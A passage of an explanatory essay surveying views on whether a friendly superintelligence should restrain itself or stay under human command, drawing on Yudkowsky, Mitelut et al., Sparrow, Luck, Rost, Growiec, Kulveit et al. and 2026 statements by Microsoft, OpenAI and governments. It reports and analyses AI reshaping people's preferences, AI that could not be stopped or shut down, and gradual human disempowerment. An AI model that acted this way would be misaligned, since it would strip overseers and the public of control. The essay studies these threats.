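Yudkowsky compares the Culture with Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch, but he doesn't need them, because he has mustered an army before they arrive and beats her himself. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because then the children would have something to do. He thinks the Minds spoil the Culture in the same way, and asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds nearby.

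He thinks giving people small jobs wouldn't help, and dismisses these as "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". He is equally critical of Contact's good works, because the Minds could do them faster without human help and because rescuing people ends when nobody is left to rescue. He also argues that a good life in the Culture wouldn't need victims elsewhere to justify it, and that if life there isn't good, the Culture should change it.

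A commenter on the essay defends the Minds by arguing that human civilisations have repeatedly fallen to people who wanted glory or power, so a human society needs something like a Mind to protect it from them. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the Minds don't need the humans. A related defence is that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds are then a drawback people accept in exchange for the wealth. Protection alone also wouldn't require a machine that runs the trains and chooses the music. Tegmark's gatekeeper, for example, does one job and doesn't interfere with anything else.

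Yudkowsky objects to having far greater minds on the same playing field as humans now, but not to their existence. He thinks the universe probably contains many such minds, and he hopes that people will grow into them themselves at a pace they enjoy. A village chess player can live happily knowing that grandmasters exist, but it would be different if one joined the village club and won every game. Yudkowsky wants either to keep superintelligences off the field or to create human-level people whose emotions are different, so that they don't mind the superintelligences' presence. He prefers a superintelligence that isn't a person and doesn't become a character in the human story.

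### How help can weaken people

A machine with no feelings or ambitions could still take over everyone's life by helping too much. *Free to Optimize*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, uses law to explore this problem. Courts follow precedent even when a judge can think of a better ruling, because people need to know how the law will apply before they sign a contract. The law is meant to give people a predictable setting in which to pursue their own ends, not to make everything turn out for the best.

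For Yudkowsky, living by one's own strength means steering one's own future, at least roughly. A helper also steers that future, in about the same direction. Human helpers can't foresee much, so they leave the person a lot to do, but a superintelligence might find every useful step before the person did. Such help could weaken people in two ways.

A superintelligence's help could break the link between what people choose and what they get. If Ruth opens a bakery and the superintelligence will make sure it succeeds whatever she does, its success no longer has much to do with her. She may also stop trying if she is certain that help will come, even where her effort would still make a difference. Yudkowsky gives the example of children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, some of whom never do much because they don't feel enough need to, even though there are still things for them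 to do.

Hiding the help, as Tegmark's protector god does, might restore Ruth's motivation, but her bakery would still succeed whatever she did. Yudkowsky also rejects the deception. He wants to actually steer his own life, not just believe that he does, and he sees no reason why a friendly machine couldn't respect that wish.

Even a very small amount of help can break the link between a person's effort and the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and leaves you to earn the rest. You appear to have done 99.975% of the work, but the AI would have made up a larger shortfall too.

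If you had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have foreseen this too and given you the whole million. You would have finished with $1,000,000 however much you were going to work. A different AI might give you $1,000,000 whatever it expected you to do, and leave you to earn anything more.

| What you would earn | Top-up AI gives | You finish with | Flat-sum AI gives | You finish with |
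|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat-sum AI gives the hard worker 4,000 times as much, but it interferes less, because each dollar the worker earns still leaves them a dollar better off. Similarly, if a welfare benefit falls by a pound for each pound of wages, its recipients gain nothing by working, but they would keep all their wages if everybody received an equal payment instead.

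One objection is that once the AI has handed over $250 and left, you really will be poor if you stay in bed. Yudkowsky's reply draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a smaller sum beside it. People who take only the closed box reason that the prediction will almost certainly match their choice. By the same reasoning, the AI would have left you a million if you had been going to stay in bed. Philosophers who would take both boxes won't accept this. A commenter proposes a test that avoids the puzzle, which is to ask how much the results would have differed if you had been going to work more or less hard, counting what the AI would have done differently. The top-up AI fails this test and the flat-sum AI passes.

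The test also applies to a stranger case. Suppose the AI wanted you to finish with exactly $1,999,750 and calculated that it should give you $1,000,000 to get you there. You would receive the same money and do the same work, but your effort would again make no difference, because the AI would have adjusted the gift to produce the same total. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes people's wishes depend on how a machine reaches its decisions as well as on what it does. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care who cured it or how, but in their own lives people partly want to have achieved things themselves.

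You might work less hard with a million dollars in the bank, as some heirs do, and the example leaves out this drawback of the flat gift. A secret $250 would make your effort pointless without reducing your motivation. If you were openly given a million, your effort would still count, but you would have less reason to make any. So the larger gift leaves your choices mattering more only if you keep making them.

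### Better rules instead of gifts

Yudkowsky proposes that the machine improve the conditions under which everybody lives and then stop interfering. He observes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplane, as they might pray to a god, because they know that gravity applies without exception. They learn how it works and build aeroplanes that stay up. A superintelligence could give people better rules of this kind, stable enough to rely on and simple enough to understand, and leave the world "free of meddling gods beyond that". He doesn't insist that this is the best possible kind of help, but he thinks anything people choose instead should be at least as good.

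Suppose, for example, that all injuries healed overnight. Ruth could rely on this when she decided whether to climb a cliff, as climbers now rely on the strength of a rope. But she would get no warning that her business partner was a bore, and if she baked bread that nobody liked, the bakery would close.

One commenter doubts that the rules could be simple. The improvements people want concern things like fairness and safety, which are very complicated in physical terms, so applying the rules might take a mind. People would then be living under an alien intelligence again, though a kindly one. Another comment replies that the rules only need to be predictable to humans. A judge's reasoning is extremely complex as a physical process, but people can often predict the verdict because they reason in much the same way. That reply works for flagrant cases. If the rule prevented cheating, people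 would know that they couldn't sell a painted stone as gold. They would be less sure whether they could advertise a house with a flattering photograph, and would have to wait and see what the machine did.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagines that after setting up such a world, the machine would fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when people no longer needed it. He admits that this picture suits his temperament. He is strongly individualistic, and his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. For that reason, he thinks he has no right to build the picture into a machine that everyone else will have to live with.

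### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that how much a superintelligence does for people should depend on what humanity would want if it could decide under better conditions, rather than on what programmers choose.

Yudkowsky explains extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who decides to ask for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition", unlike his decision, is for box B, which he would ask for if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a person's volition further means working out what they would want if they also thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. The machine would do this for everybody, taking account of how people would influence one another as they matured together. It would then act where the resulting wishes cohered, meaning that many people would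 strongly want the same thing and few would strongly oppose it, and leave the options open where they diverged.

This isn't a majority vote, because a strong, settled wish shared by 10% of people could outweigh a faint, muddled one shared by 60%. Yudkowsky would also have the machine give more weight to objections than to approval, so that it would need much more agreement to steer humanity toward a particular future than to keep it out of a disaster. Later in the paper he doubts whether the first version should include this rule, because it might make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct.

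He expects this process to produce restraint. He guesses that people would choose a few background rules that anyone could learn in a reasonable time, and would not want a machine to "optimize every detail of individual lives". But he leaves the rules out of the design because his guesses might be wrong, because the rules would be harder to remove later than to add, and because they matter only if people want to live in that sort of world. If humanity's considered wish was to have no such machine, the machine should shut itself down in an orderly way.

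Under this proposal, the humanoids in Williamson's town went wrong because they worked from a short list of values, safety and happiness, that left out liberty. Yudkowsky thinks any short list would fail in a similar way, because people care about hundreds of things and programmers would omit some of them. Even a list with "leave people alone" at the top would have this defect, since it might keep the machine from ending a plague that everyone would have wanted it to end.

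But restraint becomes less secure, because it now depends on a prediction about what billions of people would want. Yudkowsky admits that their wishes might be too chaotic to extrapolate, in which case he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. His paper describes a goal but not how to build it, and he declared parts of it obsolete before he had finished revising it. Ruth also couldn't easily check the result. If a machine told her what she would have wanted after fifty more years of reflection, she would find it hard to argue, even if the machine was wrong.

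### When a machine changes what people want

Fred's diamond stays in box B while the machine works out what he wants, but a machine that serves human wishes may change them as it does so. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this could happen even with AI systems that faithfully do what people intend, which is what many researchers mean by a safe AI. The system wouldn't need to lie or seek power. A system that aims to satisfy people will tend to simplify their wishes, because a few simple wishes are easier to satisfy than many complicated ones. People might not notice, because they can feel in control of their lives when they aren't.

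They illustrate this with a mouse in a small grid whose squares contain food, company, danger and the unknown. An AI that looks after the mouse removes the danger, then most of the other squares, and leaves the mouse with the minimum it needs to survive.

Their mathematical model measures agency by the goals a person could pursue. If the goals open to someone at time *t* are *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, that person's agency is the sum

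*F*ₜ = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + …

where *f* reflects how good each goal would be for the person and how capable the person is of achieving it. An intent-aligned system chooses whichever action it expects people to rate most highly. Since *F* plays no separate part in that choice, people's ratings can rise while *F* falls. Mitelut and colleagues want the system to maximise the expected rating plus a measure of everyone's future agency, with a special weight on any goal whose value drops, so that big gains in one goal can't excuse the loss of another.

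The weight doesn't achieve this as written. Suppose a person has two goals worth 10 each, and an action would raise one to 25 and destroy the other. Total agency would rise from 20 to 25. The formula multiplies the weight by the damaged goal's remaining value, which is zero, so the total stays at 25 and the action still counts as an improvement. A penalty based on how much value the person lost would work better. This fault can be fixed and doesn't affect the argument that a system should count agency separately.

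They also simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four options that pay equally well in the long run. In the first version, the options ranged from a certain reward of 1 to a 1% chance of 100. An AI that only watched favoured some options over others, judging them best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because lucky runs of large rewards distorted its estimates. In the second version, the value the person placed on each option drifted at random, and without an AI the person kept using all four. The simulation then added an AI that recommended the option it expected the person to value most, and each recommendation made that option slightly more valuable to the person. Although this effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, the person ended up choosing a single option.

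Such a small nudge can outweigh random influences because it accumulates, while they largely cancel out. In a simple random walk, pushes of up to one unit either way would typically leave a value about 58 units from its starting point after 10,000 steps. A constant push of 1/200 of a unit would move it 50 units over the same 10,000 steps, always in the same direction.

The simulation shows what happens if a machine's influence builds up, but not that it would build up. The simulated person can't get bored, notice a rut or ignore advice. The person also collected more reward with the AI than without it, and came to value the surviving option more. Williamson's salesman likewise didn't think he had lost anything. Mitelut and colleagues would still call such a result catastrophic for humanity, while someone who cares only about satisfaction would see nothing wrong. The simulation therefore can't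 settle whether losing options that one no longer wants is a loss.

In one remedy they tried, the AI worked only from the values the person had at the start, and the options still narrowed, though less. In another, a fixed limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved the options. They acknowledge that the second result is unsurprising, because the limit rules out large influence by design. But the results suggest that a benevolent machine guided by people's wishes would have to limit its effect on their later wishes as well as consult their original ones.

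### Preventable harm, unwanted freedom and who decides

A machine that leaves people room to act will sometimes let them come to harm when it could have saved them. The best answer to this objection is that the machine should deal with emergencies first. Yudkowsky says that people who need rescuing should be rescued as fast as possible, and that the rescuer's job is then done. He expects humanity to want "emergency first aid" from the machine. On this view, restraint starts only after the machine has ended famine, disease and unwanted death. Most of the remaining harm would come from people's own choices, such as failed businesses and unhappy love affairs, and nobody could prevent all of it without making those choices for them.

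That is a good answer for people who risk their own lives, but a much weaker one when someone else gets hurt. In the Culture, a murderer is followed for life by a "slap-drone", a machine that prevents a second murder. This leaves everyone else free, but it does nothing for the first victim, whose death a Mind might have foreseen. A better rule would make murder impossible for everyone from the start, and few people would feel restricted by it. Small cruelties are harder to prevent without intruding on people's lives. To stop a father from belittling his son, a machine would have to listen at every dinner table, and the family would then be close to living with the humanoids. If it doesn't listen, the son may be hurt for the sake of a freedom that mostly benefits his father.

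People might also not want the freedom. The salesman was glad to stop work, and plenty of others would probably sign the humanoids' form. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence should hold back only if people would want it to on reflection. If the salesman would still want a life of ease after thinking it over for fifty years, the machine has no reason to deny it to him. In Banks's Culture he could have it straight away, since nothing there is compulsory.

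The two replies conflict if the salesman wants ease now but wouldn't on reflection. Yudkowsky says that if Fred has heard his human friends' argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky doesn't think a superintelligence should grant a disastrous wish just because Fred insists. Someone has to decide when ease becomes a disaster, and a machine that withheld comfort from the salesman would be overriding his wishes for his own good, rather as the humanoids do.

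Letting each person choose how much help to accept wouldn't fully solve this, because the help one person accepts affects others. Ruth may refuse all assistance with her bakery, but she won't sell much bread if her neighbours can ask the machine for better loaves. People who want to live by their own efforts may need to live among others who do the same, perhaps in something like Bostrom's technology-free zones.

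Restraint is also a decision that the machine, or whoever built it, makes for everyone. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* tells Yudkowsky that even a very indirect plan for humanity is still his own plan, and that many people would see building such a machine as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answers that dividing a pie into fair shares is not morally equivalent to seizing the whole pie, even though both involve deciding who gets what. He says the commenter's reasoning would make George Washington just a tyrant who wanted democracy.

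Yudkowsky conceded the literal point in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". His best reply is that the machine could have less and less to decide. Its programmers could switch it off, though not steer it, until they set it irrevocably in motion. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. Afterwards, as people grew wise enough for their decisions to match their considered wishes, their direct votes would take over from the machine.

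Minorities would have no guaranteed protection along the way. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might take away the other 20%'s say. He refuses to write in a bill of rights because the programmers would then be ruling the world through it. He expects people to adopt one themselves, and relies on the Last Judge in case they would do something terrible instead.

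The comparison with Washington also offers limited reassurance, because other Americans could have resisted him if he had changed his mind about giving up power. People could not resist a superintelligence that stopped intervening and later decided to return. Anyone who shares Pettit's view of domination will object to that power even if the machine never uses it. If the machine ceased to exist, this objection would no longer apply, but people would lose their protection against the next superintelligence that somebody built.

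## The view that humans must keep power over it

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligence nobody could stop would leave people unfree, however kind it was. Sparrow also argues that anyone who thinks AI research might produce such a machine should reconsider doing that research. Others share the worry but would still build a superintelligence, provided it stayed under human command.

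### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Most of those who took this seriously worked on how to make sure the machines care about human welfare, which Sparrow calls the Friendly AI problem. Some even liked the prospect. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying "We want to be the family pet".

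Sparrow thinks they all overlook what is wrong with being a pet. A dog may have comfort, freedom and an owner who adores it, but only for as long as the owner chooses.

He takes his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other can make, even if it never does. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will, without having to respect the interests of the people it affects as those people see them.

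Suppose Ruth's landlord is kind and has never evicted anyone, but can evict her whenever he likes. On the view that philosophers call negative liberty, Ruth is free in her flat as long as he leaves her alone. Pettit would say that she isn't, because she depends on his goodwill, and she may feel this when she is afraid to disagree with him. If a new law lets him evict her only for reasons that she can dispute in court, he still has some power over her but no longer dominates her. Republican philosophers use the same reasoning to reconcile freedom with democratic laws, which interfere with everybody but can be challenged by citizens.

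A friendly machine fails on this last point. Sparrow argues that even if it interfered only when that was good for people, it would still be a dictator. He has more sympathy for a machine that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and carries out their decision, as a civil service is supposed to. But he thinks this supplies only half of what freedom needs. He says power has to be "hostage to reason", which means that a government must justify itself in terms citizens accept, and that they must be able to stop it if it doesn't convince them, by overthrowing it if necessary. A superintelligence might justify itself well, but most people who write about superintelligence believe it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so only its own motives would restrain it.

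Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A rich citizen and a poor one can pass it if neither has arbitrary power over the other. People and a superintelligence could not pass it. Sparrow doubts that anyone would be reassured by looking into the machine's CCTV cameras. He expects people to pander to it in case it turned against them, and to struggle to make plans while wondering how it would react. He says many women and employees will know from experience what it is like to depend on someone's mood.

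He can't decide how likely superintelligence is, so he concludes only that if the risk is real, a concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt the research. He allows that accepting life as pets might sometimes be wise, but thinks people should still see the prospect as a threat. He also suspects that the subject gets little attention because technology money pays for much of the work on friendly AI, and the companies behind it already hold great power over their users. Even if he is right about that, it doesn't affect whether Pettit's theory is true.

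People oppose building superintelligence for various reasons, and their position now has political support. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action against uncontrolled development, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium early in 2026.

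### A machine that could not want to interfere

Suppose engineers could guarantee that a machine would never want to act against people's wishes. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks the machine would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the machine *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

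This is a large concession, since it means that some possible superintelligence would leave people free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a mind much cleverer than its makers. He also wonders whether something that can't form certain desires is an agent at all. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

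Sparrow's remaining worry is that a machine with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of what is good for people. If engineers settled that idea in 2040 and people no longer accepted it in 2140, everyone would be living under a decision they couldn't contest, made by engineers who had died, even though the machine had no wish to dominate anyone. To avoid this, the machine would have to let people revise its idea of their interests, which would already bring it close to being under their command.

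Defenders of negative liberty would say that this attention to what the machine could do is misplaced. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for applying republican liberty to AI, names Ian Carter among the philosophers who prefer to define freedom as non-interference. Their usual reply to Pettit is that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On this view, Ruth is less free under her landlord because he might evict her, so she may not be able to both keep the flat and be rude about the paintings. If he certainly won't evict her whatever she says, she can do both, and it is hard to say what freedom she lacks.

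The flattery and anxious planning that Sparrow predicts also depend on uncertainty. If people had a guarantee they could trust, both would disappear, leaving only humanity's inferior status to object to. Some people would mind that status very much, though Wozniak apparently wouldn't. In practice, the guarantee would be a forecast about a mind that nobody fully understood, so even someone who cares only about the probability of interference would have reason to worry.

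### Whether the freedom is worth what it costs

Luck's paper, a direct reply to Sparrow, compares superintelligence to a flight. People board planes although a crash would kill them, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without asking about the odds. So it matters a great deal whether the best case, life under a friendly machine, would be good or bad.

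Luck points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God. Nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal, and God could interfere in anyone's life at will. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore want God not to exist, even a God who was perfectly good and never intervened. Luck expects many readers to reject this conclusion and suggests that they give up the premise that people should want to be completely free.

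Some philosophers would accept the conclusion. Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. The comparison with God is also imperfect. A perfectly good God is good by definition, but people would have to judge a machine's goodness from its behaviour. They also have to decide whether to build the machine, a choice that doesn't arise with God.

Luck describes two futures to show that complete freedom would be a mistake. In both, people corrupted by luxury decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. In the first, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life because their superintelligence can't act against human interests. In the second, the superintelligence is able to act against those interests and stops them. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something stands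 ready to interfere for the right reasons.

The second future is clearly better, but the people in it were about to dominate somebody else. Republicans already agree that the police may stop a man from enslaving his neighbour. They object to police whom nobody can hold to account, and the example doesn't show that such police are acceptable.

Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck grants that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Another difference is that children grow up, whereas a superintelligence's power over people might never end.

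A better argument against Sparrow is based on what people would gain for themselves. About sixty million people die every year, and a friendly superintelligence might save most of them. A mother whose daughter was dying would probably agree to be a pet to save her, and it would be hard to tell her she had chosen badly. Sparrow says only that the benefits would need to be "spectacular indeed", and saving that many lives would meet that condition.

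But he leaves out some arguments for his side. The loss of freedom could be permanent, and it would affect people who never agreed to it, including everyone born later. Human scientists with weaker machines might also find many of the same cures, though more slowly. If so, the benefit of superintelligence is that those cures would come sooner, which matters enormously to people who would otherwise die waiting but much less to their great-grandchildren.

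### Why ordinary checks might not work

Democracies already give power to bodies that know more than voters do, such as central banks and constitutional courts, which raises the question of whether a superintelligence could have a similar limited mandate. Rost argues that such arrangements depend on "cognitive comparability", meaning roughly equal mental ability between those who govern and those they govern. Members of parliament may know little about monetary policy, but they can see whether prices are rising, question the central bank's governor and change the bank's powers.

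Rost tests a superintelligence with a limited mandate on six points: its legitimacy, its accountability, whether people could correct it or shut it down, whether it would dominate them, whether its powers would stay narrow, and how well the arrangement would survive stress. It fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the mandate narrow and making the arrangement more robust. The other two are more fundamental, because citizens couldn't follow the machine's reasons and could never contest its power effectively. Rost thinks these two require new political theory.

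The checks would also tend to fail together. An auditor may catch a central bank's mistake that parliament missed, because the two look at different things and can both understand what they find. With a superintelligence, every check would depend on the same human ability to understand what it was doing.

None of this implies that experts should rule because they know best. A doctor may know exactly what Ruth should eat, but that doesn't give the doctor a right to control her diet. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

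### Building it under human command

If people can't safely hand over power, they might still build a superintelligence and keep the final say. In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, Growiec (2026) bases this position on what people want.

Growiec begins by claiming that people try to maximise control over their surroundings, and he insists that this claim is empirical. He means that people try to survive and reproduce, gather resources, use them efficiently and find better ways of doing all this. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, advanced AI would have these same goals, and Growiec thinks living things share them.

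Humanity's actions often differ from what its members want, because people obstruct one another and the powerful impose their decisions on everyone else. For example, nearly everybody is cautious, yet humanity tries every dangerous technology it invents. The Manhattan Project went ahead with the first nuclear explosion despite unresolved concerns that it might ignite the atmosphere.

Growiec then asks what humanity would aim for if it could coordinate perfectly, and uses Yudkowsky's term, coherent extrapolated volition, for the answer. He thinks nobody can know all of it, because nobody knows what future technology will make possible. But he believes it is already clear that humanity would want as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible at its disposal, "while not being subordinated to anyone or anything else". On this view, control over its own future is a permanent part of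 what humanity wants. That rules out successionism, the view that it could be good for AI to take humanity's place, and would also rule out Tegmark's benevolent dictator.

Growiec's list of instrumental goals doesn't establish that people value control for its own sake, though they may well do so, and many insist on making their own mistakes. If people seek control in order to get other things, they may stop caring about it once they have those things, just as someone saving for a house may stop saving after inheriting one.

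His historical account also casts doubt on the word "permanent". He says the drive for control led people to have as many children as they could until roughly the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and later to pursue education instead. He would say that only the expression of the drive changed, but someone who handed their affairs to a trustworthy machine could say the same about that choice.

### How humanity could give an order

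Even if humanity wants to be in charge, eight billion people need a way to decide what to tell the machine. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that the most powerful systems, both institutions and AIs, should follow "the will of humanity". They reason that choosing the aim of an all-powerful system amounts to choosing humanity's future, so if humanity ought to choose its own future, it has to choose that aim. They say the paper is probably not for readers who would rather cede humanity's agency to superior machines.

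Their definition of will comes from Thomas Hobbes, who described it as the last appetite or aversion before a person acts. They extend this to a person's considered preferences across all possible futures, insofar as those preferences determine what the person does. The will of humanity at a time *t* is the set of everyone's wills,

*w*ₜ = {*w*ₜ¹, *w*ₜ², …, *w*ₜᴺ}

which they picture as an enormous table with a row for each person and a column for each possible future. Software that helps large groups deliberate would fill in as much of the table as it could. They want the result to be a public good that anyone can use, and they want governments, companies and AI developers to act on it.

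This approach is easier to check than coherent extrapolated volition because it relies on judgements that people have actually reached. A person can read what the system has recorded as their opinion and correct it. But the system will also follow people's judgements when those judgements are wrong.

The table has no rule for what to do when people disagree. Suppose a hundred people rate each of three futures out of ten, and sixty share one set of opinions while forty share another.

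| Future | Rating from each of the 60 | Rating from each of the 40 | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 520 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 700 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 600 | 6 |

A majority vote selects A, because sixty people prefer it to either alternative. Adding up the ratings selects B. A rule that protects whoever is least satisfied selects C. All three rules use the same information about what people want, so whoever picks the rule in effect picks the future. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a rule of this kind but don't commit to one.

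They think everyone should have a say in a system that affects everyone, such as the United Nations or a superintelligence, while a town council should answer only to the people it affects. That seems right, but somebody would have to decide which of a superintelligence's actions were purely local.

### What companies and governments said in 2026

By the end of 2026, leading companies and governments were publicly endorsing human command. In September, Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it intends to guide its models from 2027. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is about keeping meaningful human control over superintelligence. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability,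 autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it could only complete it by getting around the rules.

These are sensible priorities, but they wouldn't satisfy Sparrow on their own. If a superintelligence accepted shutdown only because training had made it willing, people would still be relying on its motives.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, came closer to his position on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far it surpasses people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman add that they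 would rather never build superintelligence than have humanity give up control over its own future.

This proposal concedes that kindness isn't enough. It would keep the gap between people and machines small enough for people to cope with, preserving something like Rost's cognitive comparability. Rival companies would agree on limits and show that their safeguards worked before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

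The plan depends on rivals keeping to it, although any company that broke a limit might gain an advantage. The gap must also be measured in a way that companies can't manipulate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that OpenAI's suggested measure was easy to game. The plan may also avoid Sparrow's problem only by avoiding superintelligence, since a machine that people can keep up with may not be far more intelligent than they are.

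Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

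China's account of the talks between Xi and Trump said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) emphasises building a relationship of "strategic stability". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two governments were far apart on the day they met.

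The Chinese wording covers all AI, while Bessent's covers only military decisions and requires less. An officer who approved a thousand targets an hour on a machine's advice would be involved in every decision, but the officer's judgement would hardly affect any of them.

### When authority outlasts influence

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the world even if every machine obeyed and every parliament, court and election stayed in place. Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper, also helped write the proposal about the will of humanity.

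Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, protest and take their business elsewhere, and partly because institutions need people. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and a company has a similar reason to treat its workers tolerably. If AI did the work, fought the wars and produced the revenue, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can neglect its citizens.

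When Ruth drove a bus, for instance, her union could bring the city to a halt, and the council would negotiate by the afternoon. Once the buses drive themselves, she still has every right she had as a citizen and can still write to the council, but the council has less reason to listen.

Humans could lose power without anyone planning it. A minister lets an AI system draft the budget because it does the job better, and a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Losses in one area can also cause losses in others. People who earn less have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to change the economic rules. Machines that produce most of a society's news and entertainment may also affect what its people think of asking for.

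Law could change in a similar way. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a company whose founder is its only human. AI agents do its market research, design its product and prepare its pitch to investors. Such agents will have to comply with the law, and they will also have reasons to use it, by signing contracts and going to court. AI can already draft statutes and interpret contracts. Kolt hopes that people and AI agents will reshape the law together in ways that preserve human agency. But if most contracts were between machines, and machines drafted rules and settled disputes, the legislature might approve changes that few of its members understood.

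Such a legislature might still have the right to switch the machines off. Rost argues that such a power counts only if the people who hold it can use it with the abilities they already have. A parliament that could shut down its AI only by stopping the hospitals, the electricity supply and tax collection would formally have the final say but would rarely dare to use it.

One answer is that obedient machines could help people notice that they were losing influence. If Ruth had a superhuman adviser that was loyal to her, she could ask it whether this was happening to her and what to do about it. This would help a great deal if everyone had an equally good adviser, but less if the advice was to slow down and a rival country refused to.

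Pensioners are a more awkward case for Kulveit and colleagues. Most don't work or fight, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. So people can keep political influence after the economy has stopped needing their labour. But pensioners' votes count because officials, judges and soldiers uphold elections, and those people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If machines did these jobs, elections would depend on how the machines were designed and whose orders they followed.

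### Whose command it would be

"Human command" could mean that everyone votes on what the superintelligence does, or that one person controls it. Growiec expects that one of a handful of unusual people will decide to launch it, acting for humanity without its consent and under pressure from rivals. He mentions Altman and Trump as possibilities. If such a person kept control of an obedient superintelligence, he would dominate everyone else by Pettit's definition, and Sparrow's argument about kind owners would apply to him unchanged.

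An obedient machine would also remove an old limit on rulers' power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. If machines did that work and obeyed every order, a ruler would need almost nobody's cooperation. People might be safer under a friendly machine that answered to no one than under such a ruler.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives as one way to keep humanity's options open. It also suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date would help only if the people in charge could not cancel it. Altman and Brockman say that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, which may be true, but if five companies held that power, almost everyone would still have no share in it.

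Even if command were shared more widely, billions of people couldn't vote on every decision, and a majority could still assign Ruth her dormitory bed. Pettit's standard of "equally shared control" requires that people be able to challenge and remove whoever gives the orders, not that everyone give them. For removal to work, a superintelligence would have to stop obeying its commander on the day he lost office, even if he ordered it to continue.

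## The view that humans should join or be succeeded by greater minds

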